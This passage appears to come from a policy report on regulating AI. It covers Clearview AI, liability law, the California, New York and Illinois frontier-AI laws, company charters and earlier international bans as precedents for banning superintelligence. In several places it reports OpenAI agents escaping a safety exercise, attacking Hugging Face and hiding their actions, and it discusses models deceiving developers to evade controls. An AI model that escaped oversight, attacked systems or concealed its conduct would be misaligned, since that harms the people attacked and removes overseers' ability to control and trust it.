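Besides legislation, AI Now relies heavily on trade unions, which can bargain over AI directly with employers. The Writers Guild of America did this in 2023, winning limits on Hollywood studios' use of AI after a strike of almost five months. AI Now also wants to reduce the power of the largest technology companies, but some of its demands could work against that aim. Google can easily afford independent testing and a large legal department, while a new competitor might not be able to.

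The burden of proof may be the hardest part to put into practice. The Statement on Superintelligence makes a similar demand, but only for a technology that does not yet exist. AI Now would apply it to products already in wide use, and nobody can show that a hiring program will never treat an applicant unfairly. Regulators would have to decide how much unfairness to tolerate, and compare it with that of the human recruiters the program replaced.

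### A company that sells face recognition to police

Clearview AI, an American company, has come up against most of these rules. It copied billions of photos of people from the web without their permission and lets police search them for a face.

**Collection.** Clearview's copying of photos of faces broke the GDPR. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €96 million between 2022 and 2024, but the privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that the company was ignoring them. Clearview has no office in the EU and says EU law does not apply to it. Article 5 of the EU AI Act now also bans untargeted scraping of facial images.

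Illinois had more success with its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their face data, and lets individuals sue for a fixed sum without proving any loss. The FTC could also order the company to delete its matching software along with the photos, as it ordered Everalbum to do, but it has not.

The AI Act bans the sale of some systems and only the use of others. Nobody may sell a system that builds its database by untargeted scraping. But a company may sell police a system that compares live video with the force's own watchlist, because that ban covers only use, as Mondaq's *Prohibited AI Practices* points out. In 2022, Clearview settled a case under the Illinois law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States, or to police in Illinois until 2027.

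**Use.** A European police force would need a judge's approval for live face scanning. American police have no equivalent federal rule, but some cities, including Detroit, have made their own. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Face-recognition software, made by a different company, had matched his old driving licence photo to blurry footage from a shop. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone.

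**Redress.** Williams received $300,000 from the city and nothing from the software company. Under the AI LEAD Act, he could have tried to sue the company too, but the case would have been difficult. The printout the police relied on carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead, so a claim about inadequate warnings would probably fail. He could argue that the police's error was a foreseeable misuse because police were always likely to treat a lead as an identification. He would still have to show that the software was defective, and such software may not be able to do better with a blurry picture.

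In Europe, someone in Williams's position could complain to a regulator under the AI Act and ask for an explanation of some decisions, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act gives victims no compensation, so they would have to seek it under the GDPR or national law.

Clearview could not afford to pay a large settlement to the people whose photos it copied, so in 2025 an American judge approved one that gave them a 23% stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. As a result, they will receive more money if Clearview sells more face recognition.

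### Where these rules fall short

#### National security

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A spy agency could therefore score citizens on their social behaviour without breaking Article 5. The ban in the British superintelligence bill is stricter on government, since it expressly binds the Crown.

The word "exclusively" limits the exception. If a police force and a spy agency share a face-recognition system, the police still have to obey the Act when they use it to investigate ordinary crimes. Human rights law has no such exception. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Moscow's use of face recognition to find a man who had protested peacefully on the metro. But Russia had already left the court's system, and such rulings usually come years after the surveillance.

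#### Weak enforcement

An agency can withdraw an order it has imposed. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. The FTC cited the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI.

The best reply is to let victims sue, so that enforcement does not depend on one agency's priorities. The Illinois law changed Clearview's business more than four European regulators did, even though their powers were much larger on paper. It probably helped that Clearview is an American company, with customers and assets that an American court could reach. The Dutch regulator has also considered holding Clearview's directors personally responsible, which would be harder to ignore than a fine on a company with no European office.

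A ban on superintelligence would have the same trouble with foreign companies, and with governments that lost interest in enforcing it.

#### Harms that people discover late

Williams found out about the face-recognition match because a detective accidentally revealed it during questioning. Many people never learn that software affected their arrest or job application, so they have no reason to sue.

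Compulsory record-keeping helps because it lets a lawyer or regulator reconstruct what a system did. The AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed this duty along with others. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over harm that happened before it became law, subject to a four-year time limit, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The law firm thinks this could be unfair to companies because they could not have known the rules when they designed the product.

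#### Models with no fixed use

A list of forbidden uses works best for a product with one purpose. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a model that writes software, gives medical advice and operates a web browser.

One way to avoid this problem is to require safeguards against a particular result without listing the products that might produce it, as the nudification ban does. Drafters could copy its wording for other harms, such as help with fraud. Liability law is more flexible because it covers harms that nobody listed. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability would apply however careful the developer had been. But both approaches depend on someone being able to foresee the misuse or trace the harm to a defect.

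In addition to its list, the EU requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the American pause, to assess and reduce serious risks whatever their customers use the model for. But most of the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke out of a safety exercise and attacked Hugging Face.

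Hacking is already a crime, but prosecutors normally have to show that a person intended it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking in civil and criminal courts. The bill would not need a list of permitted or forbidden uses, but a company would become liable only after its agents had broken into somebody's computers.

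## Can the law regulate the companies instead of the technology?

The bill by Hawley and Murphy would make AI companies liable after their agents had hacked someone. Entity-based regulation would make companies take precautions earlier. It gives a company duties because of its size or spending, and these can cover the whole business, including research that never becomes a product. California adopted a partial version in 2025, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require companies to disclose a good deal about their most advanced AI, but none lets officials stop a company from building it.

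### Why a model is a poor trigger

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the main case for regulating the companies, and Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House's science and technology office. It focuses on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think laws that apply to individual models will often miss the dangerous ones.

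Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Late that year OpenAI released o1, which does better on hard problems when it uses more computation on each one. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at programming, and they think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

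Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the computers fail partway, and it has to repeat 2 × 10²⁵ of them. The model is over the threshold only if the repeated operations count. Developers also use existing models to write training material for new ones, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computation counts too. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be regulated in one and exempt in another.

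*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives the case for regulating by compute: for a given type of model, compute tracks ability closely and is fairly easy to measure. That case was stronger when almost all the computation went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025) points to growing evidence that this period is ending, which would make it harder for regulators to predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it.

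A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking for one. A company that never tested its model for deception would have nothing to report, and the public currently gets most of what it knows about dangerous abilities from those tests.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or quietly abolish the committee that reviews its safety decisions. It might own a capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that does, and the two could be dangerous together. Rules on how models are used would also miss many of these problems, since customers can rarely tell that a model learned during training to deceive people.

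### Which companies, and which duties?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. OpenAI would have qualified, since Epoch AI estimates that it spent $5 billion on research computing alone in 2024. The $1 billion threshold is only an illustration, and lawmakers could count spending on computing instead.

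Proponents of regulating AI companies compare them to banks. A regulator can approve a medicine once because the pills don't normally become more dangerous after they leave the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank mismanages its risks, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's products than a medicine, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and its owner keeps changing it.

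The sample law doesn't fully avoid the problem of defining advanced AI. It counts only research aimed at broad abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, which is about as vague as the definitions in the superintelligence bills. The vagueness matters less here because the law would cover a company spending $5 billion on such research however a court read the phrase, but it would matter to a company spending close to $1 billion.

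The mildest laws would only require disclosure. A company might report regularly on any major new abilities it has found in its systems and how it tested for them, and report separately before a risky decision. Regular reports would avoid arguments over whether an updated model counts as a new one. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest could resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and constant inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these options, partly because they may disagree with each other.

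### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a mix like this could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of a compute threshold's faults.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act despite a White House order that threatened states with lawsuits and less broadband funding over their AI laws, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), reports that Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

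| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million last year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
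| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Large developers, every two years | Large developers, every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Large developers, every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff, who can sue | None in the Act | Safety staff, but no right to sue under the Act |
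| Maximum fine (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A framework is a company's written plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out largely by itself, or a model escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries could cover systems like the Claude models that lead part of Anthropic's research.

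The incident deadlines apply to only four kinds of incident, three of which require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they were doing, so the attack might fit the fourth category. But the laws exclude tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and the agents had escaped from a safety exercise, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company had nothing to report.

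#### Audits and whistleblowers

Under the Illinois law, the auditor must know about AI safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can't make payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may forbid copying and note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few firms are likely to qualify, because few accountants or AI researchers know both auditing and AI safety.

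The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework and the law's disclosure rules. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year.

Whistleblowers might reveal problems that an auditor misses. California and Illinois forbid developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This protection covers only staff whose job includes dealing with the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who noticed a problem by chance would have to rely on general employment law.

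A Californian employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, only has to show that whistleblowing contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that the employee can win only an injunction and legal fees under SB 53, although remedies under other laws remain available. The Illinois law forbids retaliation but does not list it among the violations that carry a fine, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law.

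### Two companies with equally capable models

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the models are equally capable. One company had $400 million in revenue last year and the other had $600 million.

| Rule | Company with $400 million | Company with $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents; no fines under the Act | Must also publish a framework and risk assessments; can be fined |
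| New York RAISE Act | Same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Must also register and help pay for the regulator |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as New York | Same as New York, plus an annual audit from 2028 |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | Covered if it spends over $1 billion on research | Covered if it spends over $1 billion on research |
| US superintelligence bill | Needs a charter | Needs a charter |

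The laws in all three states impose duties on the smaller company, but their fines apply only to large developers. If the smaller company concealed a serious incident, a state attorney general would probably have to sue under another law, such as one on unfair business practices.

Revenue is an odd measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion within a year of its 2024 launch without selling anything. A company with no revenue would not be a "large" developer in any of the three states, even if it openly said it was building superintelligence. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it once it spent enough.

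The revenue test also lags because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2027 to $4 billion in 2028 would not face the stricter duties until 2029.

### When a large company works through a small one

All three laws add the revenue of affiliates to the developer's own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share its owner. If a group with $50 billion in revenue created a subsidiary with no sales to train its models, the subsidiary would count as large from the start.

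The group might have a better chance of avoiding SB 53 if it divided the computation. One subsidiary could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and pass it to a sister company, which would apply another 3 × 10²⁵. The finished model would be over the threshold, because the laws add later training to the original run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used that much computing power, and it combines affiliates' revenue but not their computation. Under a literal reading, neither subsidiary qualifies. New York and Illinois avoid this problem by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and California could copy that wording.

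Minority stakes are harder to deal with. A giant company could fund a start-up, supply it with chips and license its models without controlling it. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI when Britain's competition regulator examined their partnership. After more than a year, the regulator concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. An American court might apply a different test, but on similar facts it could leave the investor's revenue out of the calculation.

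Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to see through most such schemes. Judges already disregard sham companies in other areas of law, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to hide would be obvious. That seems right for sham subsidiaries, but not for a genuine start-up with a rich investor.

### Company charters

The superintelligence bill by Sanders and Casar would go much further than the state laws because it would require a company to have a charter from the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence, as well as approval for each release.

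New York and Illinois already forbid large developers from building or running frontier models there without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is much weaker than a charter. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject it because they think the company is dangerous. A company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the regulator's costs.

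Banking is the closest precedent for the charter. Before a new national bank opens, a federal regulator examines its managers, capital and business plan. Examiners then return regularly, and the regulator can remove executives or close the bank. Nuclear licensing applies more directly to the technology, because American regulators license each reactor and the people who operate its controls. The Sanders and Casar bill would combine the two approaches by having the department approve both the company and its systems.

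Bank regulators can compare a bank's capital with its loans, and nuclear regulators can compare a reactor's cooling system with an engineering standard. Nobody has an equivalent measure for a company that wants to build a system more capable than its own staff. The new department could start with things it knows how to check, such as computer security and whether the safety team can delay a release, but a company could pass all of those checks and still build something it can't control.

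The law would also need a procedure for when a company loses its charter. When an American bank fails, regulators usually transfer its deposits to another bank within days. If the department closed an AI company, someone would have to take custody of its models and decide whether hospitals and businesses could keep using them.

The federal government may already be exercising a similar power without a statute. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. But the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the review process Trump ordered in June 2026 as voluntary. If ARI is right, a charter law might give companies more protection than they have now, because it could specify the criteria and let companies appeal.

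### The White House Accord and other promises

Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

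This timetable would bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But companies must hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may have little to measure companies against. Because the Accord is voluntary, the White House can put political pressure on a company that misses a deadline but cannot fine it.

A promise becomes enforceable when the law specifies who can act on a breach and what the company loses. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test to release a model sooner. If the promise is in a framework that SB 53 requires, California's attorney general can sue, because the law makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework. A promise to run a named test before release is much easier to enforce than a promise to test "as appropriate".

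All three laws still allow a company to weaken the promises in its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years.

The fines are also small. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. For most violations, a company might worry less about the fine than about bad publicity or how a broken promise could be used against it in a later lawsuit.

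*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding companies instead. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that volunteered. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Losing that protection could cost a company far more than $1 million, but some victims would be unable to sue the developer while the protection lasted.

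### Disclosure leaves dangerous work legal

A company could write in its framework that it intends to build superintelligence, describe some precautions, follow them, and comply with all three state laws. ARI points out that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. People who want a ban on superintelligence could fairly object that these laws only regulate documentation.

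Ball and Ramakrishnan would reply that the paperwork is useful when nobody agrees on how large the risks are. Legislators can't write good rules about dangers that only the companies have seen. The same trigger could also support much tougher duties later, including a duty to stop. A separate question is whether any such duty is enough for irreversible harm.

### Large companies may shape the rules

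Legislators weakened both older laws through amendments. A list of amendments to SB 53 prepared for the California Assembly shows that they lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment in New York cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. Earlier versions of RAISE also required outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

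These changes are what one would expect if the industry had influence, but they don't prove that it did. New York's amendment also brought its law closer to California's, which helps everyone who has to follow both. The $500 million threshold favours small companies over large ones.

Auditors may be easier to influence than legislators. In Illinois, an AI company chooses and pays its auditor, and can replace it the following year. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001, and was earning about as much from Enron for consulting as for auditing. The Illinois law doesn't say whether a consulting contract counts as a forbidden financial interest. After Enron, Congress created a public board to inspect company auditors, and Illinois has nothing similar for AI.

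Officials in Washington are considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law. The securities industry has had one for decades. The obvious risk is that the industry would control the body, but an article in Lawfare argues that every regulator faces this risk and that careful design can limit it. All frontier developers would have to obey the body's rules, and a company could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Such a body could probably hire better engineers than a state agency can. Much would depend on whether the supervisor was willing to overrule the body.

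### Small and foreign developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to this. Rules on possessing such models might be necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. In the meantime, they recommend making important infrastructure harder to attack.

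California's legislature anticipated part of this. In SB 53, it acknowledged that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks, and it required a state department to recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature would still have to adopt those updates.

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. A foreign company therefore can't avoid it merely by training elsewhere. But a Chinese company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no American office or bank account. It might also fall below the computation threshold for these laws. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of that amount.

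Koonin (2026) argues that governments can feasibly regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that their usual methods are much weaker against companies developing it around the world, partly because it is hard to verify what those companies are doing. A national ban has the same weakness. Rules for companies may have a slight advantage, because a foreign developer that wants American customers has a reason to register.

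### Using competition law against concentrated power

Competition law can reduce a company's power by blocking mergers, forbidding contracts that shut out rivals, or splitting the company up. Supervision alone leaves that power in place. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. Arm's designs are in nearly every smartphone, and Nvidia's rivals depended on them.

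The American case against Google shows both the reach of these laws and their limits. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI app, Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. But the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and the order came almost five years after the government sued. Being large is not illegal in itself, so a company that came to dominate AI purely by building better models would probably not be breaking the law.

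More competition could also increase the danger of superintelligence. Five companies with similar models may feel more pressure to skip a safety test than one company with a long lead.

Competition law might even obstruct cooperation on safety. Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to their models' abilities, but competition authorities investigate agreements of this kind, in which rivals hold back their products. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies might persuade a court that their agreement was more like an ordinary technical standard. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting safety agreements that a public regulator supervises.

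## When can a ban do what rules of conduct cannot?

A ban can achieve more than rules of conduct when a harm would be too large for anyone to pay for, impossible to undo, and impossible to prevent with any known precaution. The harms from hiring software and face recognition don't fit that description, but those from superintelligence would if the people who fear it are right. A ban also needs a clear boundary and a way to check compliance, and earlier bans on weapons, chemicals and cloning have a mixed record on both.

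### When a company cannot pay for the damage

The law can control a dangerous activity through liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, or through safety regulation, which makes them take precautions beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two on four factors in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). Liability works well if companies understand their risks better than officials do, because they can choose the most effective precautions themselves. It works badly if a company could not pay for the harm, or if victims are unlikely to sue. The fourth factor is administrative cost, since inspectors must be paid every year but liability costs little to administer until there is an accident.

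Many present harms call for both liability and rules of conduct. A family that blames a chatbot for a death knows whom to sue, and the company can usually pay. A rejected job applicant who never learns that software played a part in the decision cannot sue, so liability also needs record-keeping rules. Neither case requires a ban on the technology.

The main difficulty with holding companies liable for catastrophes is their ability to pay. Suppose an AI company has assets of $10 billion and plans a project with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. If it hopes to make $2 billion from the project, it has a financial reason to go ahead, even though the expected damage is five times the profit.

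The company would also take too little care. Suppose a security system costing $500 million would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion but the company's expected liability by only $50 million, so the company would not buy it. Buying it would make financial sense only for a company with more than $100 billion to lose.

Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), using the example of an electricity company that has $100 million in assets and builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing. In the earlier example of the security system, a company would then buy the system if it had more than $50 billion to lose. But a court can apply a negligence rule only if it knows what proper care is, and nobody knows that for superintelligence.

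Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could observe the company's precautions and charge accordingly. A fair premium for the $1 trillion risk would be $10 billion, which would stop the project. But the insurer would also have to be able to pay $1 trillion.

Dean Ball, who opposes a ban, accepts much of this. In a debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, published as Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball said that a pandemic made with an AI model might cause $100 trillion of damage, which would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most victims uncompensated. He agreed that governments have good reason to do more than wait for lawsuits when risks are this extreme. Tegmark raised the case in which "we're all extinct" and a company would have no one to compensate.

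This argument supports acting in advance, but it does not yet justify a ban. A regulator could order the company to buy the security system and then let the project continue. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using liability and safety regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack information and companies can escape paying for harm. To justify a ban, supporters also have to show that no known precaution makes the risk tolerable, or that officials could not tell which projects were safe.

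### When nobody can undo the mistake

Prison can deter people who have too little money to fear a fine. But it does little to deter a developer who believes a system is safe, and after a large enough catastrophe there would be no court to try anyone. Penalties therefore cannot prevent human extinction unless they apply to earlier steps, which is why the serious drafts also restrict precursors.

Irreversibility also rules out the usual way of improving safety laws, which is to learn from accidents. Tegmark pointed out in the debate that people drove cars for years before governments required seat belts, and used fire long before they wrote fire codes. They could learn this way because most people survived the accidents. Tegmark thinks hydrogen bombs were already too dangerous for that approach, and that superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

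A suicide or a wrongful imprisonment is irreversible for the people it happens to, but legislators can still change the rules to protect others. A government that bans superintelligence by mistake can likewise repeal the ban. Repeal might not undo all the harm, though, because people may die during the delay from diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

### Resilience as an alternative

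Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of this reasoning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people to remain in control of AI as it spreads, and they call a catastrophic loss of control "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, rather than restrict who can build powerful AI. This would include funding better defences against hacking and setting up early warning systems.

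They argue that restriction leaves society relying on a single barrier. If someone leaks a powerful model or finds a cheaper way to train one, that barrier fails and no other defense is ready. Restriction also leaves more people dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can affect them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They think open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to keep adding restrictions.

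Scher and colleagues, who drafted the superintelligence treaty, reply that defence is sometimes much harder than attack, and that this may be true of biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, there may first be a period when attackers can use AI to break into systems that nobody has yet secured. A superintelligence might also invent a kind of attack that nobody had thought to prepare for.

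They do think there is a physical bottleneck, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Chips are a bottleneck today, but unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computation needed for a given AI ability has been falling by a factor of three every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also reassured that organisations require a system to do well at minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face count against this argument, because they escaped from a safety exercise before anyone had trusted them with anything. But the attack was far from catastrophic, and resilience is meant to handle incidents of that size.

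They compare the risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observations resolved that uncertainty, and they hope research can do the same for AI. But researchers who build more capable AI to find out whether it is dangerous may create that danger, whereas observing an asteroid does not make it more likely to hit.

Governments could adopt many resilience measures alongside a ban. For instance, screening synthetic DNA orders makes biological attacks harder whether or not the attacker uses AI. The two approaches conflict mainly over open models and competition between developers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour both because they spread power and help defenders, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

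### Four earlier bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Under its general-purpose criterion, countries may not have germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory can keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne of it. Because the ban does not depend on a list of germs, it also covers germs that nobody had created in 1972.

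The Biological Weapons Convention's great weakness is enforcement. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001. Filippa Lentzos, an expert on biological threats quoted in the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, says that nobody can verify this treaty as reliably as the nuclear ones. Dangerous germs have legitimate uses, and a laboratory can destroy them before inspectors arrive.

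The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by controlling a list of chemicals, which has grown from eight to nearly 100. A list is clear, since a factory manager can look up whether a chemical is on it, but it misses anything the drafters left off. Many manufacturers replaced the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Countries had to amend the treaty in 2016 to control these too.

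Britain introduced its cloning ban because an older definition seemed to have failed. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the existing law on embryos did not cover cloned ones, because it defined an embryo as the result of fertilisation. Parliament passed the new ban within three weeks. The ban prohibited only placing a cloned embryo in a woman, so it did not stop scientists from cloning embryos for research. It also applied only in Britain. The United Nations tried to agree on a worldwide treaty, but countries disagreed about research cloning and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005.

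The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so its scope depends on what the designer intended. It exempts blindness that is a side effect of another legitimate military use, so an army can use a laser to measure the distance to a target even if the laser might blind someone. A Chinese arms company was already advertising a portable blinding laser in 1995, although the protocol is often cited as a ban on a weapon that did not yet exist.

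| Ban | How compliance is checked | What people could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No formal inspections; countries share information and can complain to the UN Security Council | Conventional weapons and, for some countries, nuclear ones |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Countries report production and trade; scientists measure the chemicals in the air | Other refrigerants and propellants, with a fund to help poorer countries switch |
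| Reproductive cloning in Britain | A regulator licenses and inspects fertility clinics | IVF, donated eggs or sperm, and adoption |
| Blinding lasers | No inspections | Ordinary weapons, and lasers that dazzle temporarily |

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four at changing what a large industry does. Air measurements make violations hard for any government to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The cloning and laser bans are harder to judge. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, but few people want to, and attempts to clone animals often fail.

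### How superintelligence compares

None of these bans had a target as valuable as superintelligence. The chemical companies could make money by selling replacements for CFCs. Tegmark proposes replacing superintelligence with controllable AI tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. These tools might satisfy a hospital, but not investors who have paid for a system that can do every job. The pressure to violate or repeal a ban on superintelligence would therefore be much stronger.

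The boundary is also less clear than a list of chemicals, but a general-purpose criterion could help. Under such a criterion, a treaty might prohibit anyone from holding AI chips of types and in quantities that no permitted use could justify. A company with 100,000 chips would have to explain why the connections between them were fast enough to train a new model if it only wanted to run existing ones.

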